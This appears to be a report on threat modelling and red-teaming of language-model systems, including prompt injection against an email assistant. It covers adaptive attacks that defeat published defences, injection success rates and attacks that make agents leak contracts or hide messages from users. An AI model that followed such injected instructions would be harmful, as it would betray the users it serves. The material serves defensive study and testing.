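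1. Map the flows of data from the point where it enters to the model's output, marking the "probabilistic trust boundaries".
2. Go through the adapted list of threats at each boundary.
3. Draw attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps that could achieve it.
4. Choose defences according to risk scores.

The risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means the attack takes considerable resources and has no public tools, and 5 means it needs little skill because automated tools exist. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

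Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the framework in an isolated environment on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The researchers wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories, ran each three times, and had two reviewers judge the results. About 80 per cent of attempts succeeded. After the researchers stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around each email to show the model that it was data, the success rate fell to about 15 per cent and the risk score fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium).

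Those percentages must be rounded, since 15 per cent of 150 attempts is 22.5. More seriously, a medium score may falsely reassure the company. After the changes, instructions hidden in retrieved documents still succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The likelihood scale accounts for how hard an attack is but not for how often an attacker can repeat it.

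The impact score of 5 is also doubtful. In the published example, the chatbot said it had made a customer an administrator, then printed what looked like a user database. The paper describes no user database connected to the chatbot and no tool for changing anyone's rights, so the model may have made both up. This would still count as a success, because the test counts any departure from the chatbot's job, but the damage would be far smaller. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and that they tested only one small system.

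Their version of elevation of privilege fits the email assistant badly. Forwarding a contract is a normal part of the assistant's job, so safety training doesn't prevent it. The assistant is a confused deputy, doing that job for the wrong person. An analyst who labels this attack "alignment bypass" will probably send it to the people who train the model, even though whoever manages permissions could block the attack the same day.

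*ASTRIDE* (2025) instead keeps the original six threat categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents. It also uses AI models to read a system diagram and draft the analysis. With the extra category, analysts don't have to misclassify a jailbreak as a kind of administrator access. The drawback is that an attack like the one on the contracts belongs in both the new category and several of the old ones.

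### MAESTRO's layers

Agents are hard to represent in a data-flow diagram. The security firm Bishop Fox says a single agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor, and may be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially hostile outsider to another. For the email assistant, analysts can avoid much of this difficulty by drawing the model, the controlling program and the tools separately, but that gets harder when several agents pass work to one another.

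Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, compared six established methods, including STRIDE, and judged that none of them dealt adequately with unpredictable agents, attacks on machine learning, or agents that collude or compete. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers and gives a list of threats for each:

- foundation models
- data operations, including the stores from which the agent retrieves documents
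- agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents
- deployment and infrastructure
- evaluation and observability, meaning the testing and monitoring of agents
- security and compliance, which runs through all the other layers
- the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents.

MAESTRO lists many threats, including 13 in the ecosystem layer alone, which range from stolen agent identities to fake reviews that promote a malicious agent. It also mixes software and AI weaknesses, listing tampered software packages and hijacked servers alongside poisoned data and model theft. As a list of things to think about, MAESTRO is closer to a hybrid than either version of STRIDE-AI.

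It is less helpful for seeing how the steps of one attack connect. The theft of the contracts would appear as misuse of a tool in the ecosystem layer and as data theft in the data layer, while the stranger's message might belong with input attacks in the framework layer. Huang tells analysts to consider how layers interact, but they still have to connect the entries themselves.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which analyses a system that lets AI agents make payments, shows one way to cover software and AI weaknesses in one threat model. It describes each threat by who acts, where they act, what they can do and what they want, then adds MAESTRO's layers as tags. For instance, an attack that relies on the model's response to poisoned text gets the foundation-model tag, while one that changes a tool's description gets the ecosystem tag. The tags help check that no layer has been forgotten, but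 most of the information about the attack is in the four-part description.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

A checklist of general threats leaves analysts to think up the actual attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes two catalogues of attackers' techniques that help with this. ATT&CK covers ordinary systems, and ATLAS covers AI systems. Both group the techniques under the tactics they serve.

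According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), the current version of ATT&CK came out on October 13. Its section on company systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also adds some techniques that concern AI, so the coverage of the two catalogues is less clearly divided than before.

ATLAS is smaller and growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A later count from EC-Council, a company that certifies security staff, gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, as seems likely, the total has grown by about half. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has expanded its coverage of agents and language models. *SoK* (2026),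 a survey of prompt injection, lists some of the entries, including poisoning an agent's tools or memory and planting false documents for it to retrieve.

MITRE also grades each ATLAS technique by the evidence for it. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" if testers have shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it. A small team with only a week could sensibly start with the realized techniques.

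Cunningham and Dotter say that traditional security models remain essential but miss attack paths specific to AI, which is why MITRE created ATLAS. Having separate catalogues for traditional and AI attacks creates another problem, because an attacker can combine the two. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives an example from mobile networks that control machinery. An intruder gets in by ordinary means, moves to another computer, stops an AI monitoring system from detecting attacks, and then interferes with the machinery. No single MITRE catalogue covers the whole sequence, so the paper uses entries from several.

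Few official links connect the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that ATLAS published cross-references for 33 of them. The researchers matched the rest to ATLAS by comparing the attackers' aims. They labelled these matches as their own inferences, and another hospital's analysts might match the techniques differently.

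Labels also change. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to its *Updates* (2026). A company with years of findings filed under the old name would have to re-sort them before comparing them with new ones.

MITRE itself has used a method closer to a hybrid. In February 2026 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the techniques as a flow, and looked for "chokepoints", or techniques that attackers rely on. Finding chokepoints is more useful to a defender than listing techniques, because a defence at a chokepoint can stop several attacks. For the email assistant, sending mail to outsiders is an obvious candidate for a chokepoint.

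### Writing down a whole attack

The template used by Microsoft's AI red team can hold a complete attack of either kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow one record to contain several techniques, several weaknesses and several impacts, and they take labels from ATT&CK and ATLAS whenever they can. For the theft of the contracts, a record might look like this:

- *System:* the assistant, including the mailbox, file search and sending tool.
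- *Actor:* an outsider who knows the employee's address.
- *TTPs:* indirect prompt injection, then collection of files, then sending them out by email.
- *Weakness:* the model obeys text in messages, the search account can open every folder, and the sending tool accepts any address.
- *Impact:* draft contracts reach a stranger.

The entry for weaknesses is the most useful because each weakness has a different owner, and fixing any one of them would prevent at least part of this theft. For example, if the search account had only the employee's access, the attacker could still steal what the employee can read, but not the files in the legal folder.

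The template allows a single record to combine ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques, but Microsoft has yet to publish one that does. Four of the five case studies use technique codes only from ATLAS, and the fifth, on the flaw in the video tool, uses codes only from ATT&CK. The team also carried out an attack that combined prompt injection with code execution, but described it in a paragraph of prose rather than in the template.

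CSET uses a similar table, and one of its two examples is almost the same product, a company assistant that can read, write and send email and has access to private data. CSET improves on Microsoft's template by giving the assistant's privileges their own column. Yet neither of the defences it suggests, ignoring malicious prompts in emails and reporting attackers to support staff, would reduce those privileges. CSET offers these as potential defences, not a complete list, but they show how easily people can record an assistant's privileges and then focus on its judgement again.

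The table's main purpose is to tell testers which attacks are in scope and what counts as harm. CSET warns that a tool built to test whether strangers can trick an assistant into leaking data will not measure the risk that the same assistant destroys something while working for an honest user. A company would need a separate row for that second risk.

### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues provide one of the few tests of these methods on a real product. They searched a database of research papers in June 2025 and narrowed 337 results to eight methods, from which they chose three designed for generative AI. They applied each to the same system at a small or medium-sized company.

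The system resembles the invented assistant. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks them, and produces market reports for each customer. The diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers focused on four processes that use generative AI and on the data going into and out of them.

The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE to four groups of assets: data, model, environment and process. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI components such as prompts to the diagram and uses software to suggest threats from ATLAS and other collections.

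To compare the results, the researchers used a list from OWASP, whose best-known publication is a top ten of risks to web applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications does the same for products built on language models. (OWASP has also produced a separate set of threats for agents.)

| OWASP category | Meaning | Methods that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
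| Sensitive information disclosure | Output gives away private data | All three |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or library from outside has a flaw | None |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data or the model | All three |
| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | None |
| Excessive agency | The product has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | None |
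| System prompt leakage | The developer's standing instructions get out | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index used to retrieve documents has a flaw | Did not apply |
| Misinformation | People rely on false output | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Heavy use runs up costs or stops the service | All three |

No method found more than four of the nine categories that applied. The methods did best on what goes into a model and worst on what surrounds it or happens afterwards. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap on supply chains to the methods' diagrams, which have no way to show outside libraries or similar components. ThreatFinderAI missed these categories even though it had access to the most outside knowledge.

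If the methods gave the same results on the email assistant, two of them would warn the company about the stranger's message, which it can make less likely to work but can't rule out. The company could block the attack completely by restricting the assistant's power to write to anyone, but none of the methods would warn it about that power under the heading of excessive agency.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale for qualities such as effectiveness and effort. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every quality, probably because its software did some of the work. ADMIn scored lower on several, perhaps because a third of it deals with attacks on models, which this company buys from a supplier. All three methods scored lowest for finding socio-technical threats. The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and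 data leaks, and one said the team would not have caught leaks through cloud services on its own.

The study covered one system. The developers had read a report on the results but hadn't used the methods themselves, so their scores are first impressions. The researchers also decided which OWASP category each threat belonged to and left out doubtful matches, which may understate the coverage of the AI-as-a-Service framework. That framework includes "evasion" attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change what the model does, and a more generous reader might have counted these as prompt injection.

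The study has two further limits as evidence about hybrid threat models. Nobody attacked the system, so a missed category is a gap compared with OWASP's list but not necessarily a missed flaw. The researchers also looked only at the parts that use AI, so they did not test whether the methods would find an ordinary weakness elsewhere, or an attack that started there and ended at the model.

All three methods date from 2024. MAESTRO came later and explicitly lists supply-chain attacks and tool misuse, so it might have done better on the same system. But its much longer lists would have meant more work for developers who mainly asked for templates, short training sessions and less effort.

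### What an extended checklist leaves out

One could argue that STRIDE needs no extension because its six threats describe effects, and attacks on AI have the same effects as other attacks, such as leaked data, stopped services and people gaining privileges they shouldn't have. People have also adapted STRIDE for cars, connected devices and industrial control systems without anyone concluding that these need a separate kind of threat model. This fits the view of Sinha and colleagues that existing security methods can be adapted to new technology.

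But analysts use a checklist to remember things, and seeing the word "tampering" beside the mailbox will not make someone think of indirect prompt injection if they have never heard of it. The extensions are therefore worth having, and the threats they add can go on the same diagram as the ordinary ones. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2025 case study, analysed both kinds in a single exercise. So one threat model can cover software and AI weaknesses, and the theft of the contracts suggests that it should.

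An extended checklist is only part of a hybrid threat model, because it can cover both software and AI weaknesses and still miss every path between them. Analysts have to add those paths. A system with 27 data flows has far too many possible paths to trace, so the most practical approach is probably to choose a few kinds of serious damage and work backwards from each, as Microsoft's red team does. A team that started from "a stranger gets the contracts" would soon reach the sending tool and have to ask why it accepts any address.

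This approach works less well for harm without an attacker. If the assistant summarises a contract wrongly and the employee signs it, nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything. Microsoft's template can record this case, with the employee as the actor, but someone has to think of it first. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest marking on the diagram where a false output could travel and who is supposed to check it. That would add little to a diagram the team needs anyway. It would also help with attacks, since a person who checks outgoing mail may catch both mistakes and theft.

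The developers in their study also wanted findings to go straight into the company's ticketing system, with a clear owner for each. That is reasonable, but separate tickets for the model, the search account and the sending tool would split up the attack path the team has just traced. The company would do better to open a single ticket for the theft and keep it open until someone shows that the contracts can no longer be stolen that way.

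## Whether AI weaknesses can be fixed like software bugs

A company can close the ticket for an ordinary software bug once a developer has corrected the code and a tester has confirmed that the attack no longer works. The ticket is much harder to close when the problem is that a language model followed instructions in a stranger's email. Developers can make the model less likely to follow such instructions, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it won't while it still reads the email.

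### Why SQL injection has a complete remedy

SQL is a language many programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up orders by surname, and a careless developer wrote code that pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command. The database can't distinguish the developer's text from the customer's. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can therefore change what the command does, perhaps making it return everybody's orders.

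The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure before it reads the value that fills the placeholder. It then only compares that value with the surnames it holds. If a customer types a whole SQL command, the database searches for a person with that name and finds nobody. This works for every input, including those no tester has thought of, and a developer can confirm it by reading the code.

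People don't always use the remedies available to them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites. This slightly overstates their rarity, since in 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. But MOVEit's maker could repair the flaw once it knew about it.

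A language model receives trusted and untrusted text together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the model follows them only because of its training, since no separate program enforces the difference. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ, a defence that trains models to keep instructions and data apart. Their attacks succeeded in every case they tried, and most of their attacks on defences of this type were made to look like the system's own instructions.

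The format is only part of the difficulty. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, and it does so with the same machinery that follows instructions. Sometimes the employee wants the assistant to follow instructions in an email. If a colleague writes "please book a room for Tuesday" and the employee tells the assistant to deal with it, the colleague's text is both data and an instruction.

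### The "inherently confusable" deputy

The confused deputy got its name from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. The article described a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, which had permission to write to the protected directory that held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file asked the compiler to save output under that file's name. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had permission to write there and never checked whose authority it was using.

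Programmers can fix a deputy like this by making the user supply a permission along with the file's name, so that the compiler writes with the user's rights. This works because each request has an identifiable source. An email assistant's request to send out the draft contracts, however, is the product of everything in its input, so the surrounding software can't determine whether the employee or a stranger caused it.

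David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that designers should focus on limiting the damage. They should assume that a prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. Ordinary software should then constrain what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He also recommends techniques that make prompt injection harder, but warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for the job if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

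He likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the email assistant could still summarise a stranger's message, but after reading it could no longer search the legal folder or write to outsiders. That would stop the theft of the contracts, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a supplier who asked for a contract's delivery date, a routine task of the kind people buy an assistant to do. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

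Limiting the model's powers doesn't help with every injection. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve that candidate. Even if the model has no tools, the instruction can distort the score, and the recruiter can't remove the model's ability to score because that is what the recruiter needs it for. The recruiter could read the shortlisted CVs personally, but that would not help an honest candidate whom the cheat had pushed off the list.

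### Buffer overflows

Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's AI red team, are more hopeful. They expect layered defences and more careful design to largely contain prompt injections, though not eliminate them, as happened with the buffer overflows of the early 2000s. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program will run next.

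Microsoft's red team argues mostly from economics. No system is foolproof, so the defender tries to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. The team cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will get it to do so, which means training can't provide a perfect defence. But the result doesn't show how to find that prompt, and making the search too expensive for any attacker would protect a system nearly as well as making the attack impossible. To raise the cost, the team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it used on Microsoft's Phi-3 models. When the team wrote this in January 2025, jailbreaking most models was still cheap.

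David C would object to the comparison, because he groups buffer overflows with SQL injection as flaws that engineers can treat by separating data from instructions. His example is a feature in ARM processors that tags memory according to its purpose. But the history supports Microsoft better than his argument suggests, since some defences that contained buffer overflows only made attacks less likely to succeed. One of them moves parts of a program around in memory so that the attacker has to guess where to aim.

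Developers can eliminate buffer overflows in new code by writing it in a language that checks every write to memory. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. If prompt injection becomes a minor problem, it will have to be because attacks succeed less often and there are tighter limits on the damage they can do. A company that connects an assistant to all its files today is relying on progress that hasn't happened yet.

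### Spectre and internet routing

Sinha and colleagues give a different answer to the claim that unfixable flaws set AI apart. They concede that more than a decade of research on adversarial examples against image classifiers has brought little progress, but they give two examples of flaws that security practitioners have also had to accept.

Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and does the work in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but the discarded work leaves traces that another program can measure to infer secrets such as passwords. Manufacturers have kept this feature because it is a large part of what makes processors fast.

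The other is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's networks use to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Networks have traditionally accepted these announcements without verifying them. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan announced a false route, and YouTube went offline for much of the world.

In such cases, Sinha and colleagues say, the industry patches the exploits it knows about, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence. Companies now deal with prompt injection in much the same way. Sinha and colleagues even see an advantage for AI, because BGP is too entrenched to replace, while companies had not yet committed themselves to insecure ways of building AI systems. They wrote that in September 2025, and the advantage shrinks as people connect more AI assistants to their mailboxes.

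The two analogies are weaker in one respect, which is that prompt injection requires less access. Anyone with an email account can try it in plain English. Someone exploiting Spectre usually has to get code running on the victim's machine first. A false route has to come from an organisation that operates a network, or from someone who has broken into one, and operators of other networks can see it.

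Routing also has a safeguard that AI lacks, which is encryption. The designers of secure web connections assumed that the network might be hostile, so someone who diverts the traffic between a customer and a bank can't read most of it. This is a strong precedent for David C's advice to build as though the model will be fooled. But encryption works here because the networks carrying the data don't need to read it, whereas an assistant has to read the email.

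### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Marking untrusted text, training models on attacks and filtering the input all make a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. How well these defences seem to work depends heavily on who is attacking.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and tailored it to that defence. Their automated attackers repeatedly revised each attack based on the results of earlier attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

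For example, one defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Attacks from a standard test set succeeded against it as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the figures were 2 and 96 per cent. Of the four separate injection detectors tested, three missed more than 90 per cent of attacks and the fourth missed 71 per cent. Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many legitimate emails.

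On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These figures don't measure how often an attack on a live product would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a lot of computing power. The figures can't be used to rank the defences either, because different defences were given different tests. They do show that a near-zero score against old attacks is almost no evidence of security. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *PIArena* that many defences which first seemed effective worked poorly against more varied attacks and data. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

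### Injection rates in recent models

Models have become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injection attempts in the company's own tests, up from 96.23 per cent. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of about 18. OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's tests to measure the result, so the score may overstate how well the model resists other kinds of attack.

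The success rate per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, as in the email-assistant calculation, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. Persistence helps less than that formula predicts, probably because some targets resist nearly every attack while others give way quickly.

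The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model used a computer's graphical interface with extended thinking on, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent by the 200th with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A buyer who saw only the coding result might conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem.

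*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

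The attackers had the unusual advantage of seeing the conversation up to that point and knowing exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. Yet Opus 4.5's rate in the competition was about a ninth of its rate in Gray Swan's benchmark, even though Gray Swan also ran the competition. The benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, whereas the competition counted every attempt, including those by beginners. An injection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports who attacked, how many times and in what setting.

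### When a bigger collection of attacks trained a weaker agent

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on the assumption that the more attacks a model is trained on, the more resistant it becomes. The researchers used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one works. They ran both on 560 practice tasks against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, and kept every injection that succeeded.

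PISmith looked like the better tool against Qwen3-4B. It hijacked 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer managed 33.39 per cent and 4,282. The researchers then retrained the models on each collection, using two methods. One had the model copy recordings of correct behaviour, and the other let it act for itself and rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested the retrained agents on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack not used in training, two of which adapted over about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks hijacked by whichever attack did best.

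| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four rows, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, but only the first row shows a substantial gap, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the other three rows differ by only one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the two collections were also close in size, with 1,783 and 1,671 injections.

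The study doesn't show that training left agents worse off than no training. The researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), so both collections presumably helped that model somewhat.

He and colleagues think that the tools kept repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep collecting rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools include a check for variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool satisfied its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

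To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model sort the successful injections by technique, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the techniques found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. This is decent evidence that both collections were repetitive, but weaker evidence that repetition caused the gap in the first row, because the agent trained on PISmith's attacks also finished more ordinary tasks (60.82 per cent against 54.64), and an agent that gives up less often has more chances to be hijacked.

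The same trade-off was much worse on Llama-8B, which completed 40.21 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16 per cent after learning by copying. Its hijacking rates were fairly low, but that is to be expected of an agent that does so little.

PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new technique. It also trains the agent by correcting individual words of its reasoning and actions, instead of giving the whole attempt a single mark. Adaptive attackers then succeeded on no more than 10 per cent of the 40 tasks against any of the three models tested this way. According to Zorz, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. The variety of attacks used in training therefore seems to matter more than their number, though He and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and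 many earlier defences also looked good when only their developers had tested them.

### What restrictions guarantee and cost

Restricting what a model can do after it reads untrusted text is a different kind of protection because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Nothing, though it makes injection harder | Very little |
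| Training on attacks | Nothing, though it can lower the success rate a great deal | Computing, and sometimes an agent that abandons honest tasks |
| Detectors | Nothing, though they stop some crude attacks | Harmless messages blocked by mistake |
| Dropping privileges after reading untrusted text | That text can't trigger the forbidden actions | Tasks that need both the text and those actions |
| Checking where data came from before each action | Actions that break the company's rules don't happen | Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date |

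CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known example of the last row. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a design that leaves the model unchanged and adds a layer of software that checks each use of a tool, taking into account where the data came from. A company could let the email assistant send a supplier the delivery date an employee asked it to send, but stop it from sending a contract to an address that came from a stranger's message. Confining the assistant to approved services is cruder, because if it may send email at all, an injection can still put secrets into a plausible message.

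The "guarantees" in the table hold only if the restricting software has no bugs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the design writes its plans in a limited form of Python, a programming language with features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. Still, a good restriction turns part of an AI problem into an ordinary software problem, because cyber red teams know how to look for bugs in the restricting software and developers can repair them.

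A company can't prevent every harm by restricting what an agent may do. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and a hidden instruction tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The company could forbid the agent to mark anything as read, but the agent could still leave the message out. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, which are the hardest to prevent with restrictions.

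### What a red-team finding is worth

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak without making Copilot immune to injection, because the attack also needed a way to get data out. For the same reason, a red team's finding can have lasting value even if the model can still be tricked. If the finding traces the whole path from a stranger's message to the stolen contracts, the company can block that path by removing a permission, and the testers can confirm the fix as firmly as they could for an SQL flaw.

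A finding is much less useful if it reports only that a particular message fooled the model. David C warns against filtering known phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. Adding the message to the training data helps only if it teaches the model something new. If a supplier says its agent was trained on thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, with each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it.

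Some findings are also evidence about products the team has never tested. In the competition, one family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with limited time would therefore probably learn more by beating one strong model than by beating several weak ones.

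David C expects most attackers to need several tries, which may leave a trail of failed tool calls in the logs. A red team's failed attempts leave the same trail, so the company can also check whether anyone noticed it before the attack worked.

A red team's failure to break a system is stronger evidence of security if the testers knew how the system was defended. Nasr and colleagues want human testers to receive full details of the defences. A company that withholds those details will probably get a better-looking report but learn less about what a determined attacker could do.

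## How a joint red-team exercise is run and measured

A company that wants to know whether a stranger could steal contracts through its email assistant can have its cyber red team and AI testers investigate together. Most of the work would be familiar to the cyber team, which already agrees rules with a system's owner, explores the system, attacks it and reports its findings. AI makes the testing harder because the same attack can fail one day and work the next, even though nobody has changed anything.

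### Choosing the harms and the attacker

Participants start the exercise as they would in cybersecurity practice, by listing the assets, estimating what they are worth and turning the worst losses into goals for the team. Sinha and colleagues want teams to do the same for the AI parts and to estimate how likely attackers are to target them. For the email assistant, the goals might be to extract the draft contracts and to send a false payment instruction in an employee's name.

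AI systems can also cause harm without an attacker. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) tells testers to consider affected users as well as adversaries. In one of its examples, testers asked a carmaker's Japanese chatbot about the legal alcohol limit for drivers, and when they asked in English, it answered with the law of English-speaking countries. Japan's limit is much lower than England's or that of most American states, so a visitor who trusted the answer could have driven illegally. A tester had to know some traffic law to notice the error, so outside experts are most useful at the start, when the team decides what will count as a failure.

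The team then uses its threat model to profile an attacker. A cyber team might write that he sells stolen documents, knows one employee's address and has no access to the company's network. Because the target includes a model, the team should also record how many messages he can send before anyone notices, and whether he can practise. If the assistant is a commercial product, he can buy his own copy and try thousands of messages on it, so the first one he sends to the company may be one he already knows works.

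### Rules of engagement

Cyber red teams agree rules of engagement before they touch anything. These usually cover the scope, the permitted methods, legal protection, emergency contacts and a way to check whether an alarm comes from the exercise or from a real intruder. Sinha and colleagues divide the duties as follows:

| Host | Red team |
|---|---|
| States the scope, the attackers to imitate and the reports or demonstrations it wants | Advises on these from experience, then keeps to them and puts the host's goals first |
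| Gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith | Acts in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
| Sets a disclosure policy and lets the team publish after a delay | Reports flaws as the policy requires |
| Decides who will tell outside parties about a flaw, and keeps the team informed | Tells them if that is its job, and otherwise considers asking what has happened |

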